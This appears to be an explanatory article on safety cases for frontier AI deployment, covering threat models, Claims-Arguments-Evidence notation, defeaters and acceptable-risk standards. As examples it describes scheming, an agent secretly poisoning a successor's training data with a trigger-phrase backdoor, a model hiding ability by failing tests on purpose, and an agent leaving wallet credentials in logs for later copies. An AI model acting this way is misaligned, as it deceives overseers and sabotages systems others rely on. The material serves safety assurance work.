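# Safety cases for AI deployment: claims, arguments and evidence, divided by threat model

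## What a safety case is and which decision it supports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that aims to show a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers and regulators have relied on safety cases for decades in nuclear power, offshore oil and railways. Since 2024, AI developers and governments have been trying to adapt them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A safety case usually supports a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to build a plant, license a railway operator or deploy a new AI model. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for faults in it, and someone with authority, such as a board or a regulator, decides.

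*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) splits a safety case into four components: an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective is the condition the system must meet to count as safe enough. In one sketch, for a language model open to the public, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. An objective has to concern outcomes. "We followed the industry standard" does not qualify, because it describes the developer's conduct and can be true even if the system causes great harm.

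Evidence in the same sketch includes test results, reports from outside "red teams" (people who try to make the system misbehave), consultations with experts and a forecast of how much users might improve the model after release. The argument is the reasoning that leads from this evidence to the objective, including why this evidence, in this amount, is enough. The scope is the set of conditions under which the reasoning holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account may use the model, and an AI assistant flags violations of the usage policy to staff. The scope also allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. Beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new case. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

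A safety case can also inform smaller decisions. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues give the example of a team that learns of a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) from a social media post. The team can check whether the safety case already allowed for such an attack and whether the existing safeguards still suffice.

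### Origins in British industrial regulation

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which began using safety cases for reactor designs after the Windscale accident of 1957. Legislation made them compulsory in 1965. The wider philosophy came from a government committee under Lord Robens, which argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should have to control it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended that safety cases replace the older permit system that offshore operators were still using. Buhl and colleagues list rail operators, along with nuclear and petrochemical sites, as businesses that need a regulator to approve their safety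 case before they can get a licence.

Early safety cases were long narratives, and reviewers often had to work out the reasoning themselves. British engineers began to state the argument explicitly in the late 1970s, when they were assessing an American reactor design with a computer-based emergency shutdown system and found no good way to fit software into the existing format. Notations for drawing the argument as a diagram, including Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), grew out of that work.

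DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, is a checklist of 71 objectives that developers of the most critical software have to meet. The committee that wrote it presumably had reasons for thinking that software meeting all 71 is safe, but Rushby points out that the document doesn't include them. Although this causes little trouble while new aircraft resemble old ones, nobody can tell from the list alone whether it is still right for an unfamiliar kind of system. A safety case requires the developer to write down the reasons for thinking a system is safe and take responsibility for them.

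Rules are usually public, cheap to comply with and easy to enforce consistently, whereas reviewing a safety case depends on the reviewer's judgement, and a reviewer may approve a poor case. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases are the better choice where nobody can yet specify adequate rules, where developers know much more than regulators and where there are few developers to review. Frontier AI meets these conditions fairly well.

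Safety cases have long been used, but it is hard to establish whether they improve safety. According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the introduction of safety cases, but it is impossible to tell from this figure how much of the fall was due to safety cases and how much to other things operators did after Piper Alpha. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence either way. They note that most practitioners consider the method effective, while critics say it gives false assurance.

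### What deployment covers

Deploying an AI system means releasing it to particular users or applying it to particular real tasks. External deployment includes chat products, paid access for other businesses, and publication of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Internal deployment is use only within the developer's own organisation. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal deployment from development by whether the system is already doing useful work. By that test, a model that writes code for the company's engineers is deployed even if no customer uses it.

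A safety case for releasing a model to the public does not carry over to the same model used inside the company. The public version may refuse dangerous requests and have no access to anything valuable, while the internal version may lack both of these protections. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies use for research. They also list permissions that a public chatbot never gets: reading private code, changing experimental code, starting training runs and calling on other AI systems. Employees may also be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions. Companies nevertheless relax other protections for internal use because they know the users and control the surroundings.

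Companies also tend to use their strongest systems internally first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that they have an economic reason to do so, because AI researchers are their scarcest labour and a model that can do part of a researcher's job is worth most inside the company. The paper's main concern is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming system that helped to build its successors could gain access and resources over a long period without anyone noticing. Even without scheming, internal use matters to outsiders because it shapes the models the company will sell later.

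Outsiders see very little of internal deployment. Customers, journalists and independent researchers report problems with a public product, but an internal system produces no such reports. The law does not fully make up for this. As of January 2026, according to Kwon and Casper, new statutes in California and New York explicitly covered internal use but left key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The EU's AI Act appeared to cover systems that a company puts into service for itself, with an exemption for those built and used solely for scientific research. A bill then before the US Congress had no means of enforcement against purely internal systems. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed weak controls on internal deployment before release among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

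### One test score in four documents

A safety case is easy to confuse with the many other things AI companies publish about safety. Suppose a developer gives a new model 100 hacking exercises and the model solves 12.

The test results give the score along with the exercises, the tools and the number of attempts behind it. The system card, which developers publish alongside a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards, might list the 12 in a table next to the previous model's 7 and the scores on dozens of other tests. Readers learn what the developer measured and can draw conclusions from it.

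A safety framework is a company-wide policy that the company writes before it knows how any particular model will score. It might require extra safeguards for any model that solves 50 of the exercises, so a model that solves 12 would not need them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published such policies.

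In a safety case, the score of 12 becomes evidence for a claim, such as that criminals could not use this model to shut down a hospital's network. To get from the score to the claim, the developer must show that the exercises resemble attacks on real hospitals, that the testers drew out everything the model can do, including anything it might have held back, and that the result will hold once users connect the model to better tools. The developer must also justify setting the threshold at 50. Buhl and colleagues insist that a developer show both that it followed its own framework and that following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. If any of these steps fails, the score no longer supports the claim, even if it is accurate.

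These documents can overlap. A developer may include some argument in a system card, and a safety case will normally cite the same tests. Whichever document contains it, the argument needs a clear claim about safety and reasons why the evidence establishes that claim, set out so that a reviewer can challenge them.

### Why the idea reached AI in 2024

Early safety arguments for AI models were mostly inability arguments: the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 to test and study frontier models, accepted such arguments for the models of 2024 but expected them to stop working as models improved. When it explained its programme of work on safety cases, AISI wrote that current models could not cause an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough.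 Much more capable models might need arguments based on safeguards or on the model's own dispositions, and nobody had yet worked out what a good argument of that kind would look like.

That expectation has since come true for at least one kind of risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reported that the model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a human steering each step. A developer can't argue that such a model is too weak to help with a serious cyberattack, so the case for deploying it has to rest on the safeguards around it.

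AISI was also interested in safety cases because they can fit whatever methods a company uses. Developers were taking different approaches to safety and changing them quickly, which made uniform rules hard to write. Anthropic had already included "affirmative cases" in its outline of policies for more capable models, and Google DeepMind had made a safety case, checked by a red team, part of one of its levels of protection. AISI did not think anyone could yet write a complete case for the more advanced models it had in mind, so it proposed to begin with sketches. A sketch sets out in detail the argument and evidence that one safety method would need, and guesses at results that do not exist yet. AISI reasoned that people can find flaws in a detailed sketch more easily than in a general argument, even when some of the guesses turn out wrong.

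Some safety engineering specialists think the AI field has adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment, whereas in other industries work on the case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. They write that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. An aviation regulator would not accept a case that amounts to "we looked for problems and found none". Feakins et al. add that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their record in other industries, and that this justification fails unless the field also adopts the techniques behind that record.

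The objection has become stronger as risks have moved earlier in a model's life. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge during development itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, extends the idea to training runs, though it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Researchers have still developed the method furthest for deployment decisions. But a deployment case is weaker if it leaves out how the developer trained the model, most obviously when the concern is that something went wrong in training.

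### Threat models

A frontier model could cause harm in many ways, and no single test or safeguard applies to all of them. Developers therefore divide the risk into threat models, each of which describes who or what could cause a particular harm, how, and with what result.

One threat model is data poisoning, which means altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves in a way its developers did not intend. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, to prepare the data for its next model. The agent secretly adds examples that teach the next model to write code with a hidden weakness whenever a certain phrase appears in a request, and customers install that code. Here the cause is the agent, the route is its permission to edit the data, and the result is a sabotaged model whose faults spread to everyone who relies on it.

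An outsider could aim for the same result by planting pages on the web for the company to collect as training material. This is also data poisoning, but it needs a separate threat model because filtering incoming web pages protects only against the outsider, while tighter permissions protect only against an agent that edits the data afterwards. The 12 hacking exercises out of 100 give a reviewer almost no evidence about either threat.

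## How the notation works: claims, arguments, evidence and side-claims

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a notation for setting out a safety case as a tree. The top claim is what the developer wants to establish. Narrower sub-claims support it, and evidence such as test results supports the sub-claims. At each join, the developer gives an argument for why the lower items are enough. The tree can be drawn as a diagram or written as indented text. Safety cases have no universally agreed format, though particular industries may impose their own, according to *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) from SCSC, a British network of safety engineers. Several detailed AI examples use CAE, including *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks.

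### The three elements

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that it should concern a property of a particular object. "This model cannot write a working attack on an up-to-date web browser" is a claim, whereas "cybersecurity" is a topic and "test the model's hacking skills" is an instruction. "The model is safe" has the grammatical form of a claim, but it doesn't specify which version, users or harms it covers, so two reviewers could accept it while believing different things. A claim that the developer asserts without support is an assumption, and the safety case should mark it as one.

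Evidence is an artefact, such as a test log, an audit report or the record of an interview with an expert. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call it a description of, or pointer to, some observation or experiment. People easily confuse evidence with claims. For example, "our evidence is that the model failed the test" is a claim. The evidence is the test log, which a reviewer can open and which may show something else. SCSC asks that competent people compile or approve the evidence, that others can verify it, and that the organisation keeps track of its versions. If the evidence comes from different conditions than those the claim covers, the developer must also justify the difference. AI developers often have to do this, because the tested model is rarely identical to the one customers use.

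An argument justifies inferring a claim from the evidence or sub-claims below it. In everyday English the word covers a whole chain of reasoning, but in CAE it also means a single node in the tree, whose text explains why the inference is justified. In a well-formed tree, an argument links each claim to its support, no claim depends directly or indirectly on itself, and every downward path ends in evidence or a marked assumption. Rushby notes that the structure is not always strictly a tree, since one test result may support several claims.

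### From Toulmin to the building blocks

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed writing down what justifies a step in an argument. In his best-known example, someone learns that Harry was born in Bermuda and concludes that Harry is a British subject. The step relies on the rule that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, which Toulmin called the warrant. The warrant has exceptions, and it needs its own support, which he called backing. In this example, the backing is the nationality laws. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes on self-driving cars, relates current safety case practice to this model and equates the argument in CAE with Toulmin's warrant.

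In 1998 Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield of Adelard, a London consultancy, published a method for building safety cases out of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Later work at Adelard narrowed the kinds of argument an author should use. In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) analysed the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard steps, which they called building blocks.

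Rushby thinks it unfortunate that Toulmin had so much influence on the field. In classical logic, anyone who accepts that A implies B, and that A is true, has to accept B, whatever A and B are about. Reviewers can therefore check the reasoning separately from the subject matter. Toulmin was interested in disputes over matters such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and he gave up that separation. Rushby would rather adapt logic to safety cases than abandon it. Current CAE practice combines the two approaches. It keeps a form of Toulmin's warrant in the side-claim, a claim attached to an argument step that explains why the step is valid, and it uses ordinary logic to determine whether the sub-claims and the side-claim together are enough.

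### The five blocks

Decomposition supports a claim by splitting it into sub-claims about its parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) divides the top claim of the cyber template, that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, into one sub-claim about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks. The side-claim must be that these two kinds cover every attack that matters, and that two acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total risk.

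A safety case can split a system by component, function, operating environment, stage of life or hazard. Rushby warns that a property of the parts does not always hold for the whole. Showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe. Sometimes each part needs a different sub-claim. For example, a claim that a system responds within 10 milliseconds could rest on sub-claims that its three stages take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. The side-claim would then state that passing work between the stages takes no more than the remaining 1 millisecond.

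Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing. A developer might argue that the model customers use will refuse to write malware because the version tested in the laboratory refused. The side-claim is that the two versions do not differ in any way that affects refusals. American regulators accept this kind of reasoning for some medical devices, where a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. AI safety cases rely heavily on substitution because nearly every test stands in for something the developer could not observe directly. In a deliberately hypothetical example, Barrett and colleagues go from the claim that no novel cyberattack in history caused more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of its detection to the claim that no novel attack using AI will do so. This inference depends on the side-claim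 that attacks with AI will resemble attacks without it, which a sceptic would dispute.

Concretion gives a vague claim a more precise meaning. "The model is acceptably safe" might become a claim that the model's yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below a set limit. The side-claim is that any system meeting the precise condition also meets the vague one. That side-claim is doubtful here, since a model could stay below the limit and still cause many accidents that each kill 50 people.

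Calculation derives a claim by computing a value or by mathematical proof. Suppose one filter misses 1 harmful request in 20 and a second filter misses 1 in 50. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined miss rate of 1 in 1,000. The side-claim that justifies multiplying is that the filters fail independently. If every request that gets past the second filter also gets past the first, the combined rate is 1 in 50, 20 times higher.

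Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to an artefact, usually at the bottom of the tree. A log might support the claim that a model solved 12 of 100 hacking exercises, with a side-claim that the log is complete and comes from the right version of the model. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends using this step only to support a claim about what was measured. A separate substitution step then leads to a claim about what the measurement means. A writer who merges the two steps can move from "the model solved 12 exercises" to "the model is a poor hacker" without defending the second statement.

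### Steps that prove and steps that suggest

Assurance 2.0 is a stricter form of CAE that Bloomfield and Rushby developed because many safety cases contained steps that were merely suggestive. Their rule is that the sub-claims and the side-claim, taken together, should entail the claim above them, which logicians call the parent claim:

(side-claim and sub-claim 1 and … and sub-claim *n*) → parent claim

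A step is deductive if the parent claim must be true whenever everything on the left is true. A step is inductive if the sub-claims make the parent claim more likely but could all be true while the parent claim is false.

Barrett and colleagues show how adding a side-claim can make sub-claims entail their parent claim. Their parent claim is that a company will need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline. Three sub-claims cover monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency protocol. These do not entail the seven-day limit, because the company could do all three competently and still lose a week waiting for approval between them. The side-claim rules this out by stating that the three activities follow one another without delay. Reviewers familiar with large companies will probably want evidence for this side-claim.

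An author who finds an inductive step should first look for a missing sub-claim or side-claim that would make it deductive. If the author cannot find one, Assurance 2.0 requires the author to flag the step as inductive and examine it with special care. For a case still in progress, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest temporarily attaching a side-claim that reads "something missing here" and leaving it without evidence. The author can then work on the rest of the case, with the unsupported node as a reminder of the gap.

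An author can always meet this rule by adding the side-claim "if the sub-claims are true, so is the parent claim", which makes any step deductive. Any doubt about the step then becomes doubt about the side-claim. Someone still has to deal with that doubt, but it now has a definite wording and a definite place in the tree. Barrett and colleagues also point out that a tree of valid-looking steps can contain circular reasoning or use a key term in two senses. For example, the steps do not connect if "novel attack" means an attack on a newly found flaw in one claim and an entirely new method of attack in another.

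Lee and colleagues, by contrast, argue that deduction works for fixed controls, as in "a system with no network access cannot send data out over the network", but is rarely enough for behaviour that developers discover only after training. There they recommend openly combining deduction with statistical inference, generalisation from tests, analogy with earlier systems and reasoning from a failure to its most probable cause. In practice the two positions are closer than they look, because Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the premises of a safety case are plausible rather than certain, and that somebody has to judge whether the evidence for them is strong enough. They disagree about where the uncertainty should go. Assurance 2.0 confines it as far as possible to the evidence and to explicit side-claims, which suits reviewers better because they know where to look for it.

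### A small tree and how to break it

The hacking exercises can serve as a worked example. Suppose that 20 of the 100 exercises require the model, working on its own, to shut down a simulated hospital network. The model solved 12 exercises, none of them among those 20. The developer writes:

- Claim 1: The model, working on its own, cannot shut down a real hospital's network.
  - Argument (substitution): from simulated networks to real ones.
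  - Side-claim 1: Any model that could shut down a real hospital's network on its own could also solve at least one of the 20 network exercises.
  - Claim 2: The model cannot solve any of the 20 network exercises.
    - Argument (substitution): from what the model did to what it can do.
    - Side-claim 2: If the model could solve any of the 20, it would have solved at least one during the test.
    - Claim 3: The model solved none of the 20 during the test.
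      - Argument (evidence incorporation): the log records the result of every attempt.
      - Side-claim 3: The log is complete and comes from the version that the developer plans to deploy.
      - Evidence: the test log.

Claim 1 follows from Claim 2 and Side-claim 1. A model able to shut down a real network could solve at least one of the exercises. This model cannot solve any, so it cannot shut down a real network.

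Without Side-claim 1, the tree would look as tidy as before and Claims 2 and 3 would be just as well supported, but Claim 1 would no longer follow from them. The simulated networks might all run up-to-date software, while some real hospitals still use old scanners whose manufacturers have stopped fixing security flaws. A model could fail all 20 exercises and still break into such a hospital through a scanner, so Claim 1 would be false even though Claims 2 and 3 were true. Side-claim 1 is the only sentence in the tree that connects the exercises with real hospitals. When it is included, a reviewer can ask what supports it, and the developer may have to survey the equipment that hospitals use, add exercises with old scanners or settle for a narrower Claim 1.

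Deleting Side-claim 2 leaves a different gap, because the testers may have allowed too few attempts or given the model poor tools, or the model may have failed on purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby propose checking such evidence by comparing how probable the result would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. A model that cannot attack networks will score zero out of 20, but so will a model that can and hides the ability. If hidden ability is a serious possibility, the score does little to distinguish the two cases, and a thousand more exercises of the same kind would not help much. The developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as the results of further training meant to bring out any concealed ability.

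### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument step may fail. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, each of which can arise in the hospital example.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. If an outside team reported that the model shut down a real hospital's network in a supervised trial, that would be a reason to doubt Claim 1, however good the exercises were. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, the log might come from an older version of the model, or a software fault might have recorded successful attacks as failures. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is sound. The old hospital scanners are an example, because they cast doubt on the step from simulated networks to real ones but not on the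 log or the score.

Each type calls for a different repair. Better record-keeping would resolve the complaint about the log but not the one about the scanners. Terminology varies between papers. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper uses "undercutting" for any inadequacy in the evidence, including too little testing, while *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) names only rebutting and undercutting defeaters. For a reader comparing cases, the node an objection applies to is therefore a better guide than its label.

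Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe how to handle a defeater. It often begins as a vague doubt ("I think there is something wrong here") attached to one node. Until someone investigates it, that node and every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the tree, count as unsupported. A single open doubt about Side-claim 1 therefore leaves Claim 1 unsupported, although Claims 2 and 3 keep their support. The investigation gets a small argument of its own. If it confirms the defeater, the developer has to change the case, and possibly the system, or explicitly accept the flaw as a residual risk small enough to tolerate. If it refutes the defeater, the main argument stands, and the developer can keep the objection and the answer on file for later reviewers with the same doubt.

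All this is meant to counter confirmation bias. The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, and they tend to read ambiguous results in its favour. Some engineers go further and use eliminative argumentation, in which they list the ways the top claim could be false and try to eliminate each one. CAE can accommodate this approach by treating "the top claim is false" as a defeater that the rest of the case has to refute.

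### Types of claim, argument and evidence in AI cases

The five blocks describe the form of a step in an argument and are the same for a reactor and a chatbot. Lee and colleagues set out to classify what AI safety cases contain, using 112 studies they had collected by August 2025.

Claims fall into three groups. Some are that the system is safe, either outright or compared with something else, as in "at least as safe as the previous version". Constrained claims hold only within stated limits, such as text-only use by authorised employees. Capability claims are that the system cannot do something, because its designers have cut it off from a tool or network, or because the model lacks the knowledge or refuses.

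The six families of argument partly mirror the claims. An author can argue that several layers of safeguards together meet the criteria, that the system is no worse than a comparator, that the estimated risk falls below a threshold, that engineers found and removed the cause of an earlier failure, that the system's capabilities are limited, or that the developer followed a recognised standard. Evidence falls into seven families: direct tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from real use, and studies of the model's internal workings. The categories overlap on purpose, so an argument can belong to two.

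The taxonomy is most useful for deciding what a reviewer should ask for. A claim that an AI agent cannot reach the internet calls for an inspection of its network settings, while a claim that a model will refuse dangerous requests calls for determined attempts to make it comply. The labels are less reliable for judging the strength of the reasoning. Lee and colleagues classify arguments from a model's built-in refusals as deductive, but their example rests on refusals "across tested scenarios". Inferring that the model will also refuse in untested scenarios is an inductive step unless the safety case includes a side-claim that the tests were representative.

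Their review also found recurring weaknesses in the studies. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without showing that the baseline itself was safe. Many did not say how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most 10% of the studies connected claims to monitoring after deployment, so most offered no way to notice when a claim stopped being true.

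### Comparison with Goal Structuring Notation

The main alternative to CAE is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the 1990s. The two are similar enough that Adelard's software can display a case in either. The hospital tree would translate into GSN as follows, based on Rushby's account of the notation as it stood in 2015.

| Part of the hospital tree | In CAE | In GSN |
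|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot shut down a real hospital's network" | Claim | Goal |
| The step from simulated to real networks | Argument, which the author must write | Strategy, which the author may leave out |
| "Any model that could shut down a real network could also solve at least one exercise" | Side-claim | Assumption or justification, often optional |
| The test log | Evidence | Solution |
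| What counts as a "network exercise" | Text attached to the claim | Context node |
| Direction of the arrows | From support up to the claim | From the goal down to its support |

The shapes and arrows are a matter of taste, but the optional items affect the reasoning. A GSN author may draw a line straight from "cannot solve the exercises" to "cannot shut down a real network" and consider the step obvious. Rushby objects that readers then supply their own reasons for the step, which may differ. This omission does the same damage as deleting Side-claim 1, but GSN's rules permit it.

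Rushby also finds GSN's context nodes ambiguous. A node reading "20 network exercises, version 3" might define a term, or it might assert that the testers used version 3, which could be false and needs evidence. In a standard GSN example he examines, context nodes make up more than a third of the diagram.

GSN diagrams focus on the overall structure of a case, so a reader can quickly see its general direction. GSN also offers "patterns", which are ready-made outlines for whole arguments, while CAE blocks cover one step at a time. However, a pattern's author can hardly foresee all the conditions under which a long argument holds, whereas a side-claim can state the conditions for a single step fairly exactly.

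CAE users do not always write out their side-claims. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues often leave them out of their published templates to save space, but add that a real case would have to state and justify them. The difference between the notations therefore depends partly on how people use them. A GSN author who writes out and supports every strategy and assumption produces a better case than a CAE author who copies an abbreviated template.

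Supporters of diagrams say that a picture makes a large argument easier to understand. Rushby reports this as a claim and asks how well it holds for real cases, which are far larger than textbook examples. This is a weak reason to prefer diagrams to prose. He writes several of his own examples as structured text, with headings for the claim, assumptions, premises and justification, and loses none of the logic. Diagrams also have little room for words. A box can hold the claim "The exercises are representative", but not the several pages about hospital equipment that a reviewer needs to read before deciding whether to believe it.

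## The top claim: what is said to be acceptable, for what and for how long

The top claim determines what the rest of a safety case has to support. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) outlines a case for an AI agent that works inside an AI company. The top claim is "Deployment of the agent does not pose unacceptable risk within its 1 year lifetime." The agent prepares datasets that the company uses to fine-tune models (train them further for a particular purpose) for outside partners, for example to convert invoices into spreadsheets. The agent can complete tasks on its own that would take a research engineer six to eight hours.

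A reviewer could not check this sentence on its own, because it leaves open which version of the agent the company will deploy, what counts as harm, who will use the agent and for what, whether harm after the year counts, and how much risk is too much. The rest of the paper settles some of these points, but not the acceptable level of risk.

### The parts of the claim

The system includes the model's access, safeguards and memory as well as the model itself. The agent in the example can run any code inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), send prompts to other models, and read the company's code and internal messages, but it has no unrestricted internet access. Automated monitors check its work, and people review the most suspicious outputs. In the paper's invented test results, the same model succeeds in about 50% of simulated attacks without the monitoring and about 0.75%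 with it, so a claim about "the agent" has to specify the safeguards too. An attack can also depend on the agent's memory. In one that Balesni and colleagues imagine, the agent leaves the credentials for a cryptocurrency wallet in its activity logs, where later copies of the agent might find them. The attack would work only if those copies could read old logs.

A claim can define harm by events or by the size of the damage. The paper's examples of unacceptable outcomes are mostly events, such as an agent poisoning a successor's training data unnoticed, running code without monitoring, or significantly delaying research on AI safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, uses size. Its definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If the agent poisons a dataset and a partner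 loses $20 million as a result, the event definition covers the poisoning before any money is lost, but the loss is far below OpenAI's threshold. Events are easier to test for, but a developer who uses them still has to explain why preventing them keeps the eventual damage acceptable.

The deployment context covers users, tasks and permissions. In the example, only a restricted group of employees uses the agent, and they use it only to prepare data for specialised models. The agent could do much more damage if it prepared data for the company's next flagship model. For public releases, *Safety case template for frontier AI* distinguishes gradual release from worldwide release, and access through the developer's servers from publication of the weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) likewise treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages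 with different safeguards.

"Within its 1 year lifetime" could refer to when the agent acts or to when the damage occurs. If the agent poisons a dataset in the eleventh month, the model trained on it might first misdirect a payment the following year. The claim should cover whatever the agent does during the year, even if the damage comes later. A developer also has to keep track of the unit in which the risk is stated. If the risk is 1 in 100,000 per dataset and the agent prepares 1,000 datasets a year, the yearly risk is about 1%, assuming the risks are independent.

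In the paper's example, a judge decides that 0.75% is acceptable, but the paper gives no standard for that decision. The figure is the chance that an attack succeeds if the agent attempts one, not the yearly risk. If there were a 10% chance that the agent would attempt exactly one attack during the year, the yearly probability of a successful attack would be 0.075%. The word "unacceptable" could refer to a limit on either the yearly risk or the success rate of attacks.

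### From a vague claim to a checkable one

The following rewrite adds one part at a time. The figures are invented.

1. Starting point: "The agent is safe."
2. Add the system: "Version 3 of the agent, with the tools, memory and monitoring listed in the annex, is safe."
3. Add the harm: "Version 3, as listed, will not cause a death or losses above $10 million."
4. Add the context: "Version 3, as listed, will not cause a death or losses above $10 million while up to 40 trained employees use it to prepare fine-tuning data for partner companies."
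5. Add the period: "… through anything it does during 2027, even if the damage comes later."
6. Add the threshold: "The probability that this happens is below 1 in 10,000."

The third version already rules something out, but it is too strong because no developer can show that an accident will never happen. The threshold in the last step turns it into a claim that evidence could support. Nobody can observe a probability of 1 in 10,000 in one year of use, so the claim is "checkable" only in the sense that a reviewer can tell which evidence counts for or against it and can notice when the developer changes one of its terms.

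The final version is more precise, but it does not cover a theft of $9 million, or sabotaged safety research unless someone can trace a death or a large loss to it. The developer should therefore keep the original sentence at the top and place the precise one below it as a concretion. A reviewer who thinks the $10 million limit is too high, or the list of harms too short, can then object to the side-claim that joins the two claims.

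### Four standards of acceptable risk

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Acceptable risk is the amount that whoever has authority over an activity is willing to allow, usually after safeguards are in place, and it is rarely zero. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews how established industries set this level and how AI developers differ from them.

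One standard is an absolute limit on probability. In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An absolute limit gives people the same protection whichever company creates the risk, and it doesn't loosen when competitors become careless. But somebody has to estimate the probability, which is much harder for a new kind of AI system than for an aircraft part with a long service record.

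A limit on added risk, also called marginal risk, compares the world with the system to the world without it. Similarly, European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The argument for limiting added risk is that a developer should be responsible for what its product changes. For example, if a chatbot repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, withholding the chatbot doesn't protect anyone.

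The claim then depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found AI developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. A baseline that moves with each release can hide a steady rise in risk. If every new model is 10% riskier than the one before, each increase looks modest, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times as high. A fixed baseline avoids this. For help with biological and chemical weapons, one of the risk tiers in OpenAI's framework uses unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

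The distinction matters less for the data-preparing agent. Nearly all the risk that it poisons the data is added risk, because that risk would not exist without the agent. The developer could subtract only the risk that employees doing the work instead would make mistakes or commit sabotage.

The third standard requires a developer to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Some risks are intolerable whatever the cost of reducing them, and some are low enough to need no further work. For risks in between, the developer has to keep making improvements that are reasonably practicable. This suits a field in which safeguards are improving quickly, because a developer can't stop as soon as it meets a limit. The standard also requires judgements about cost. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead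 of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Whether another 20% for a further safeguard would be reasonable depends on how much risk it removes and how much weight the company's budget should get. Without an upper limit on tolerable risk, a developer could use ALARP to justify deploying a very dangerous system on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to make it safer.

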